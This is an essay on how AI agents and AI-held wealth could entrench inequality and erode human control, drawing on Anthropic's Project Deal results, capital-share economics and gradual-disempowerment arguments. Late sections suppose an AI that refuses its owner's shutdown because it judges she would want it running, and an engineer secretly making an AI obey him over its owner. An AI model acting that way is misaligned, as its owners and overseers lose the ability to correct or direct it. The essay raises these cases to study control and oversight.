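Rich people have always hired better lawyers, and Sharp and colleagues leave open whether society should judge inequality in agents more strictly than inequality in lawyers. They also think agents could narrow existing gaps. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* that agents could give ordinary people the kind of help that mainly the wealthy now get from lawyers, brokers and personal assistants. If Ines already has a lawyer and Ruth has none,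 a free agent that can challenge an unfair bill helps Ruth more.

But companies charge more for better agents, and Sharp and colleagues expect basic ones to be widely available but the most valuable uses to remain unequally shared. They discuss universal basic agency, a proposal to entitle everyone to an agent good enough to be really useful, even if other people had better or more agents. Ruth would live better under this scheme, but Ines's agents could still beat hers.

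Several studies of AI at work found that less experienced staff gained the most from it. Those employees were using AI as a tool. Sharp and colleagues think it is far from clear that the finding would hold for agents that run a whole process with little human help. Their paper mainly offers a framework and has no data of its own on agents competing on people's behalf, but Anthropic has some.

### When some people got a weaker agent

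Project Deal, the marketplace in which an agent bought itself ping-pong balls, was also an experiment on unequal agents. Anthropic recruited 69 employees in its San Francisco office and gave each $100. Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, what prices they wanted, and how their agent should negotiate. The agents then posted listings on Slack, haggled and closed deals without checking back with anyone. They had so little information that one bought an employee the exact snowboard that person already owned.

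Anthropic ran four versions of the market with the same people and belongings. In two versions, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and less capable model. Only one of the four markets was real, and all its agents used Opus. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees met to swap the goods. Participants did not learn which market was real, or how the markets differed, until they had answered a survey.

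| Outcome | Opus compared with Haiku |
|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | About 2 more |
| Chance of selling a listed item | 7 percentage points higher, not statistically significant |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower |
| Satisfaction with deals, from 1 to 7 | 0.2 points higher, not statistically significant |
| Fairness of deals, from 1 to 7 | 4.05 for Opus, 4.06 for Haiku |

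In one case, the same two people traded the same broken folding bike for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. The differences were usually smaller, but the median price was only $12. The average participant in the real market made about five deals, counting both purchases and sales. At the usual differences, a weaker agent would have cost someone roughly $14 over five deals, which is quite a lot for a person who started with $100.

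Twenty-eight of the employees had Opus in one of the mixed markets and Haiku in the other. Of these, 17 ranked their results in the Opus market higher and 11 ranked their Haiku results higher, a split that could easily be chance. Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents did not notice their disadvantage.

That may be right, but the evidence is weak. With only 28 people, a moderate preference for Opus would be hard to detect. The fairness scale ran from "unfair to one party" to "unfair to the other", so deals that were unfair in opposite directions could still average 4. Both mixed markets were also simulations, so nobody lost money to a better agent, and people might examine a bad deal more closely if they had to hand over the bike.

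The employees did have an unusually good chance to notice in one respect, though, because Anthropic showed them their results from all four markets before they answered. Outside an experiment, Ruth would see only the deal her own agent made, not the one a better agent would have made for her.

People's sense of their own standing may not match what they hold. Resources moved, at least on paper, from people with weaker agents to people with stronger ones, and the losers felt about as fairly treated as the winners. A loss of $14 that nobody notices doesn't change anybody's rank. But if the same thing happened with every purchase for thirty years, the difference would show in the two women's houses and cars, and the neighbours might well decide that Ines was simply better with money.

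Some participants worried about how their agent's manners would reflect on them. One, Mark, told Claude that because the other traders were coworkers, it was important "to be thought of as nice and not a haggler". Another, Brian, asked for hard bargaining and low opening offers. Anthropic found that aggressive instructions made no significant difference to what people received or paid, after accounting for the higher asking prices that aggressive sellers had set. Mark could therefore protect a reputation among colleagues at little or no cost. The quality of the model mattered more than the instructions people gave it, and better models usually cost more outside an experiment.

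### How a lead could compound

Ines's AI can also widen her lead by investing, without dealing with Ruth's AI. Trammell and Patel's *Capital in the 22nd Century* gives the main argument that wealth gaps will grow without limit once machines can do all the work.

At present, as rich people accumulate capital, each unit earns less, which partly limits the growth of their fortunes. Capital means everything productive besides labour, such as tools, buildings and software, and most of it needs workers. Someone with only two hands gets less use from a third hammer than from the first two. Accumulation also raises wages, because workers have more equipment to use.

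How strong this effect is depends on how easily firms can replace workers with capital. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, *σ*. In a standard model, where *K* is capital and *L* is labour, total income from capital divided by total income from labour is proportional to

(*K* / *L*)^((*σ* − 1)/*σ*)

If *σ* is 0.5, the exponent is −1, so doubling capital per worker halves this ratio and workers get a larger share of income. If *σ* is 2, the exponent is 0.5, and the same doubling raises the ratio by about 41%. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies as strong evidence that capital has not been a good substitute for labour, at least in the United States.

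They expect advanced AI and robots to reverse this. Robots that can run a factory and build the next one without human workers would stay useful however many there are, so nearly all income would eventually go to their owners. Working hard would no longer help people without capital catch up.

Trammell and Patel use the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. For Americans it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital and everybody held the same mix of assets, income would become as unequal as wealth. But the poorest half of Americans hold about half their wealth in property, mostly their own homes, and an ordinary house gains little from automation. Shares gain more, and the Gini coefficient for share ownership is at least about 0.9. Trammell and Patel suggest that the coefficient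 for income might settle at around 0.95. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

They don't think it would settle even there, because rich people tend to save more of their income and earn higher returns. Some of the fastest-growing companies are private and open only to large investors, and private firms' share of US corporate capital has grown from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Good advice also takes a smaller share of a large fortune. An AI adviser that charges $1,000 a year takes 0.002% of Ines's $50 million, but 20% of somebody else's $5,000.

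Suppose two families live entirely on their investments, which return 20% a year. One starts with $1 million and saves half of its returns, so its wealth grows by 10% a year. The other starts with $2 million and saves three quarters, so its wealth grows by 15%. After 50 years the first family has about $117 million and the second has about $2.2 billion. The second family started with twice as much as the first and now has about 18 times as much.

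The first family is still just one place behind the second. If people care mainly about rank, as the international income surveys suggest, the widening gap matters less than the fact that hardly anyone can overtake anyone else.

Trammell and Patel give several reasons to expect less economic mobility. Today, the founders of new companies sometimes overtake the heirs of old fortunes, but when AIs are the entrepreneurs, the profits go to whoever already owns them. An heir who squanders a fortune could not earn it back by working. Rich families might also use trusts, or AIs that stick to fixed instructions, to stop their descendants from spending too much. The tunnel effect, in which young people take other people's success as a good sign for themselves, would presumably disappear once nobody expected to move up.

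People at the top of a fixed ranking might also get less respect. Milanović (2026) estimates in *The End Of Upward Mobility*, an essay written with Nils Gilman, that about 30% of Americans in the top tenth by income are also in the top tenth both for earnings from work and for income from capital. They can get credit for their skill as well as for the resources they control. If AI did their jobs and left them with only their investments, they would look more like heirs. Trammell and Patel point out that people see inequality from inherited capital as less fair than inequality from work.

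### Could wages still matter?

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) replies that Trammell and Patel have jumped to an extreme case. Capital's share of income might rise from its historical 30 or 40% to 60 or 70% and then stop. Labour's share would fall to zero only if machines were perfect substitutes for people, with no task left in which humans had a comparative advantage, or if capital kept growing faster than labour for ever.

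People keep adding to capital only if it earns enough to make up for waiting and for wear and tear. Albrecht puts the reward for waiting at 3 to 5% a year. Fast progress also makes last year's machines obsolete, which raises the return investors need. Trammell and Patel themselves cite an estimate that AI chips lose 30% of their value each year, so an investor who wants 4% after depreciation needs 34% before it. If returns fall below that level, for example because land runs short or because buyers have less and less use for more chips, capital stops growing relative to labour and wages don't collapse.

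Albrecht also disagrees with Trammell and Patel about what to do. Trammell and Patel want a steeply progressive tax on capital, with heavy taxes on large inheritances and subsidies for small ones. They accept that this would slow growth and would need international cooperation, because investors could move their robots elsewhere. Albrecht objects that as long as workers still matter, a tax on capital leaves them with less equipment and therefore lower wages.

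Albrecht makes a good case that wages needn't disappear, but standing could become much harder to change even if they don't. If 70% of income came from capital and a few families owned most of that capital, a good salary would raise someone's standing less than it does today. Albrecht also simplifies the problem by treating inequality as the split between workers and owners, and so mostly doesn't address the argument that big investors will get further ahead of small ones.

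### Being last when everyone is rich

In the Astral Codex Ten post *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, Scott Alexander makes fun of well-off people in Silicon Valley who fear joining a "permanent underclass". He writes that even if a few oligarchs ended up owning the galaxies, some have promised to give away part of their wealth, so the worst that could happen to someone with this fear is to own a moon in somebody else's galaxy.

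Alexander restates this more soberly in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 415*. If the economy grows a hundredfold, $25,000 in the stock market today becomes $2.5 million. People with no savings could stay as well off as they are now if charity and government together redistributed 1% of all wealth, because 1% of the new economy would be as large as the entire old one. Americans already redistribute about 2% of income through charity and 25% through government. Alexander accepts that many people could have a very bad time before this growth arrives.

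The argument is about absolute wealth, and Alexander doesn't think it settles the question of pride. Some people would mind if a neighbour were permanently richer and had a moon 20% bigger than theirs. Someone who thinks in ratios might hardly notice the difference, but for someone who cares only about rank, it would be as bad as a moon 20 times bigger. Compounding could easily make the gap much larger than 20%.

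Very capable aligned AI might itself change people's relative standing. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* raises the possibility that benevolent superintelligences would even out inequalities between people, either at once or after letting the wealthy enjoy their relative status for a generation or two.

In July 2026, a scenario about a good future with AI set off an argument over whether permanent inequality is acceptable. The AI Futures Project (2026) presents the scenario, *AI 2040 Plan A*, as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China slow AI development together and delay superintelligence until 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes the scenario's "citizen's dividend", which starts at $25,000 per person per year in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035. Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, says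 the team moved its plans for dividing the galaxies to an epilogue and a supplement because they might seem too weird to policymakers in Washington.

In the epilogue, people get claims to parts of space and may sell them, so the already rich can buy other people's galaxies. Some people remain permanently poorer than others, though very rich by the standards of 2026. Critics replied that nobody's place should depend forever on who happened to have money in the decade when AI took off. They also argued that galaxies are more than luxuries, because if more energy means a longer life, someone with a thousand galaxies could live about a thousand times as long as someone with one. That would be a serious loss to the person with one galaxy even if the two never compared themselves, so only part of their objection is about standing.

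One way to prevent the problem would be to forbid people to sell their claims. Everyone would then have the same number of galaxies, and rank would depend on other things. Another way would be to hand out only part of space now and the rest over the following centuries, which would leave people a way to move up.

A commenter under the *AI 2040 Plan A* announcement doubts that most people would sell their shares of the reachable universe. Each person would own roughly a ten-billionth of it, and there might not be enough money on Earth to buy out more than a small minority. If so, holdings would stay far more equal than in the epilogue. But when Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies in the 1990s, many sold them cheaply, and a few investors ended up with control. *On Owning Galaxies* rejects the underlying assumption that property rights would survive the arrival of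 such powerful AI.

### Does growth make rivals less greedy?

Eric Drexler's essay *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* looks at this from the point of view of people who could still fight over the shares. Drexler assumes that each doubling of wealth adds about the same value, so value rises with the logarithm of wealth.

Suppose two countries each hold half of the world's resources and can share future growth equally. One considers trying to grab 90% of everything. If the attempt fails, the growth never happens and both keep what they have now. The table shows how likely success must be for the attempt to be worthwhile, first for a country that cares only about its own wealth and then for one that cares equally about its own wealth and how many times richer it is than its rival.

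| What the country cares about | World resources grow by 50% | World resources grow 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Its own wealth | 41% | 92% |
| Its own wealth and the ratio, equally | 13% | 71% |

A country that cares only about its own wealth would need to be almost certain of success before it put thousandfold growth at risk. Concern for status makes it more willing to gamble, but the prospect of growth still strongly discourages it from doing so. Drexler worries more about people who want power over others, because plenty for everybody doesn't satisfy that wish.

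The calculation depends on the growth being at risk. If the growth has already happened, or would happen whatever the two countries did, moving from 50% to 90% is worth just as much on a logarithmic scale in a rich world as in a poor one. Drexler plausibly argues that people today would care less about doubling an enormous future windfall than about doubling what they have now. But their grandchildren, born rich, might see the windfall as ordinary and resent neighbours who have twice as much.

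### More than one ladder

Alexander's other answer to the problem of the neighbour with the bigger moon is that wealth is only one kind of status. His examples in Astral Codex Ten include Jeff Bezos, the activist Malala Yousafzai, the singer Dolly Parton and Chesley Sullenberger, the pilot who landed an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009. Few people would try to rank all four on a single scale.

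The economist Vlad Tarko has developed this idea in a model. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Polycentric Status Contests*, markets tend to break up the worst status contests into competing hierarchies and to turn the most damaging ones into more useful competition for prestige. Tarko argues that governments often prop up a single hierarchy instead. These are a model's predictions about markets in general, not about markets in which AI holds most of the wealth.

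A person can still rise in any one ranking only if others fall, but with more rankings, more people can be near the top of at least one. If there were ten statistically independent rankings, about 65% of people would be in the top tenth of at least one. If the same people were in the top tenth of all ten, only 10% would be. People can also choose which ranking to care about, so a gardener who owns less than others may be content to have the best roses.

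AI-held wealth could make the rankings more alike. Ines could use her fund to collect paintings, sponsor an orchestra and send her children to the best coaches, and so rise in several rankings at once. Sharp and colleagues expect that people will also have agents manage their professional networks and look for better schooling for their children, and that early advantages in these areas may compound.

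Money adds least to a person's status where people give credit only for what someone did without help. Ines's AI could buy her an airline, but her neighbours would not admire her for a landing that the autopilot made. The experiments on AI at work suggest that observers already give people less credit for a task when AI has made it easier.

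## Owners who no longer control what their AI holds

Suppose Ines asks her AI for 10 million of her 50 million dollars to buy a vineyard. The AI truthfully explains that the money is in companies that trade mostly with one another, that their contracts run for years, and that selling now would lose most of what she put in. It recommends waiting. She doesn't understand the contracts and can check the advice only by asking another AI. She waits, asks again a year later, and gets the same answer.

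The fund is still legally hers, and the neighbours still think she is rich. But if she can't understand, direct or take back what the AI manages, her ownership is close to a formality. This is the main objection to counting AI-held resources as human. If it is right, the split of the world's resources between humans and AI matters again, at least to anyone who cares who decides how they are used.

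Ann and Ben hold 20 of their world's 1,000 units directly, and their AIs hold another 380 for them. Let *c* be the fraction of the 380 units that Ann and Ben could really redirect or take back. The share of resources under human control is then

(20 + 380 × *c*) / 1,000

People control 40% of everything if *c* is 1, 11.5% if it is 0.25, and 2% if it is 0. But if other people keep giving owners full credit for what their AIs hold, Ann counts as three times as rich as Ben in all three cases, and the credited human share stays at 40%.

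### What owning a galaxy would involve

The Plan A scenario gives people claims to parts of space, an extreme case of ownership without control. If Ines owned a galaxy a billion light years away, an order she sent today would take more than a billion years to arrive. Because the universe's expansion is accelerating, a probe could reach some galaxies from which no signal would ever get back to Earth. Machines there might follow the wishes Ines had when the probe left, but she could never change her mind or find out whether they had obeyed.

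If other people wanted the galaxy, she could still sell her claim and buy a house with the money. The claim would then be ordinary wealth, and her neighbours would have good reason to count it toward her status, even though nobody on Earth could use the galaxy itself.

A claim to property is only worth something if others respect it. A deed keeps strangers out of a house because it is recorded in a register that courts and police act on. The Aztecs had a lot of gold, and the Spanish took it. If AI ran the courts, the police and the registers, people would keep their property only as long as AI upheld their claims.

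AIs might uphold property for their own reasons, since agreeing on who owns what is usually less wasteful than fighting over it. Wolf packs, for example, mostly keep to their own territories. But an agreement among the strong need not protect anyone else. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, European governments settled rules for claiming land in Africa that protected them from one another much better than they protected Africans.

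This threat comes mainly from independent AI. An aligned AI would defend Ines's property because she wants it to. The harder problem for the proxy view is how she could lose control of a fund even when the AI managing it is aligned with her.

### Landowners and managers

Beren Millidge's *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) compares humans who own an AI economy with the landed aristocracy at the start of the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned most of the capital of the time, which was land, and they ran politics. Within one or two centuries they had become minor players, in many countries without any violence. Most growth came from factories and railways, and a successful factory owner could reinvest the profits without needing a landowner's money.

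Millidge doubts that the aristocrats could have saved themselves by investing in everything, because much of the growth is in new firms that outsiders can't easily buy into. Even now, no fund can invest in every startup. Even small losses compound. If 1% of the early owners' share passes to newcomers in each round of growth, the early owners have less than half of the economy after 69 rounds, or after seven rounds if the figure is 10%.

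This is a good argument that fortunes change hands, but the newcomers in the Industrial Revolution were people. The human share falls only if the newcomers are AIs that keep what they earn. Millidge sees little commercial reason to build such AIs and thinks they are more likely to come from mistakes, hostile people, or companies giving their systems a bit more autonomy each year.

Millidge's point about managers applies even if no AI owns anything. Shareholders know far less about a company than the people who run it, and someone with a small stake in a thousand companies has little reason to study any one of them. In practice, shareholders can do little more than stop the worst abuses. They might not be able to do even that if AIs ran the companies, worked much faster than people and operated in industries no human investor understood. Millidge therefore expects people to lose practical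 control well before they lose ownership.

The record of American universities suggests that owners can keep their wealth for a long time while others manage it. According to *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the largest university endowments earned unusually high returns between 1980 and 2010, and larger funds did better, apparently because they could hire better managers. The managers did well, but the universities still have the money. This counts against the more pessimistic view that wealth needs attention and ends up with whoever supplies it. Unlike Ines, however, the universities have boards and auditors who can understand what the managers are doing.

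Trammell and Patel's forecast that nearly everything will eventually belong to the families who are richest when AI takes over the work depends on conditions they mostly take for granted. Humans would have to remain the main owners of capital and choose sensibly among AI advisers much cleverer than themselves, and some authority would have to protect property on an enormous scale. Trammell and Patel also warn that concentrated ownership would concentrate political and military power. If the owners couldn't direct their AIs, however, they would still be rich, but someone or something else would hold that power.

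### Losing influence while every AI obeys

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of society even if each AI did exactly what its instructions required. They point out that the economy currently needs people. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and about 60% pays for labour. Companies have to hire people and sell them things they want, and people can pressure a company by striking or shopping elsewhere.

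If AI does the work, companies need people much less. A company whose staff check every decision will probably lose business to one that lets its AI decide, so each owner has a reason to tell the AI to stop asking for approval. The AIs obey, and after a while hardly any decisions involve a person.

Something similar could happen to governments, which have needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials and so have had to keep at least some of them content. Countries that live mainly on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. Kulveit and colleagues fear the same of governments that live on taxes from AI profits. Politicians would still vote on laws, but AI might tell them which laws to pass, write the text and explain what existing laws mean.

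Fixing one of these problems can make another worse. If the state shares out the wealth that AI produces, Ruth no longer needs a job, but she relies on the state for her income and the state no longer needs her taxes.

Kulveit and colleagues call it relative disempowerment when people stay well off but lose influence. They compare this to many Indigenous cultures in North America, which remain marginal within the countries around them even though their artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to get even the necessities, perhaps because AI outbids them for land and energy. That would be hard to miss, but relative disempowerment could go unnoticed for a long time because most people would be getting richer.

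Letting someone else decide is not always a loss of control, though. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and have no realistic way to get it back. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) describes a scenario by Krook in which this happens. People leave decisions to AI and stop challenging them, until a "slow and irrevocable decline" in their autonomy passes a tipping point.

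*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) suggests that people could keep control of the things they care about without directly controlling AI. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* goes further and argues that handing decisions to aligned AI could increase people's effective control, because the AI would deal better with problems too complex for them. On a small scale, someone with a thermostat controls the temperature of a room better than someone who has to tend a fire.

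If Ines tells the AI to invest her fund more cautiously, she has to take its word that it has done so. She can't check the result herself, as she could with a thermostat by feeling whether the room gets warmer.

### Asking the AI to keep its owner in control

The best reply to the objection is probably Christiano's point, in the discussion under the strategy-stealing post, that an aligned AI should also keep its principal in control of the money it makes. On this view, the AI in the vineyard story should also have kept some of the money where Ines could get at it, or at least warned her before tying it up.

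In practice, keeping Ines in control would probably require the AI to:

- keep a good part of the fund in things she could sell within weeks
- explain its main decisions in terms she could follow
- keep records that let another AI check its work or take over from it
- tell her before any step that she could not reverse

All of these cost money, because the AI would have to pass up long-term investments and miss some opportunities while it waited for her answer. Suppose this cuts her return from 20% a year to 18%, and she spends none of it. After 30 years she would have about 40% less than someone who started with the same amount and let the AI invest freely.

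If neighbours rank people by how much they have, regardless of how well they control it, that person would also outrank her. Competition for status would then give people a reason to surrender control. Someone who wanted only to live comfortably could be more careful.

Control may also be hard to define. Christiano accepts that a user might be unable to tell whether they are in control, so he wants the AI to go by what the user would think after proper reflection, which may differ from what they think now. Such an AI might occasionally refuse a correction. Christiano expects that if it understood people well enough, it would be right on average when it refused.

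That may be true, but it doesn't help Ines much. Suppose she tries to switch the AI off and it refuses, because it believes that on reflection she would want it to keep running. An AI that had simply stopped obeying her could give the same explanation. She would need a way to tell the two apart that did not depend on the AI's judgement.

In the same discussion, Wei Dai distinguishes between understanding a plan and evaluating it. With help from other AIs, Ines could take part in a procedure that scored the plan, without understanding why the plan was good. This might protect her from bad investments, but she would be relying on those AIs much as she relies on the one that runs the fund. If all these AIs were copies of one model, they might well make the same mistakes.

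People can also give up control by choice. Christiano worries that some will hand resources to an unaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time. An AI that had to carry out its principal's wishes might help them do this, though a good one would presumably argue against it first.

Even if every personal AI kept its owner in control, people could still lose influence collectively. *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* argues that a corporation's AIs can share information and follow one strategy, whereas the AIs of millions of individuals must reconcile millions of different aims. Ines could keep full control of her fund but have no say over the laws and markets that limit what it can do. If she asked her AI whether people were losing influence, it might honestly answer that they were, and that the remedy was to reform the whole government, which she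 could not do alone.

### AIs with property of their own

In another possible arrangement, AIs would earn wages and own what they bought, instead of holding resources for anyone else. Humans would live on their investments and government benefits, as many retired people do. Such AIs wouldn't have to share human goals. One that wanted only paperclips could take a job, do it properly and spend its wages on paperclips.

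The AIs would have some reason to leave the humans' money alone, because seizing it would weaken a legal system that the AIs also relied on. Each AI would also become obsolete one day, so it might oppose any rule that let the strong take property from the old and weak. This second reason is weaker, since AIs could agree to protect outdated AIs and leave humans out. Today's pensioners can vote, and their children expect to grow old themselves, whereas an AI does not expect to become human.

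Nobody would gain rank from an AI's wealth, and people who compared themselves with AIs would probably fall behind, because the AIs would earn most of the income. But a person who controls 10 units may have more influence than a person whose AI holds 290 units that she can't touch.

*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a legal form for corporations that AIs would run, and answers the objection that they might come to control much of the economy. Governments could tax the corporations and give the money to people, especially those who had lost their jobs. Taxing AIs might even do less harm than taxing people. People sometimes work less when they are taxed, but an AI may have no use for leisure. Humans would also keep the power to vote and to regulate AI.

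These are good answers as long as voters control the government, but Kulveit and colleagues doubt that this control would last. Retired humans might be free and comfortable while AI decided what became of humanity. Bales calls this disenfranchisement, according to *Reframing AI Loss of Control*.

### Rank without power, and power without rank

An office can lose power and still keep its rank for centuries. A British bill still needs the monarch's assent to become law, but no monarch has refused it since Queen Anne in 1708. The monarchy has lost nearly all its political power since then, yet the king or queen still formally ranks above the prime minister.

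After US President Woodrow Wilson had a severe stroke in October 1919, his wife Edith decided which papers and visitors reached him. Historians disagree about how much she ran the government, but the public knew little about her role at the time. Wilson kept the standing of a president, and she got no credit for whatever power she had.

An AI could have a hidden controller of this kind. Suppose Tom, an engineer at the company that makes Ines's AI, has secretly made it follow his instructions whenever they conflict with hers. Tom can direct 50 million dollars, but he lives in a rented flat and his neighbours, who hardly notice him, still invite Ines to open the village fair.

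Like a politician with a blind trust, Ines might lose very little standing if the neighbours found out that she could not direct the fund, as long as the AI kept paying for her house and parties. If it stopped, the neighbours would soon wonder whether the money was hers.

Resources that an AI holds for someone could therefore keep giving that person status long after they stopped providing any influence. Ann would still rank above Ben, both would live well, and a survey of their status would show nothing wrong. People's continued status is no evidence that they still have control, and those with the most status may be the least eager to check whether they do.

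Control needs to be measured separately. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how many major corporate decisions are made mostly by AI and how much money AI spends without supervision. Ines could run a simpler test by withdrawing a large sum each year without notice and occasionally putting a different AI in charge for a month.

Even if she passed the test every time, that wouldn't show that everyone could pass it at once. A bank that can repay any one customer on an ordinary day can't repay all of them together, because it has lent out most of the money. If people everywhere tried to take their resources back from AI in the same month, they would have to run factories and power grids they no longer understood.
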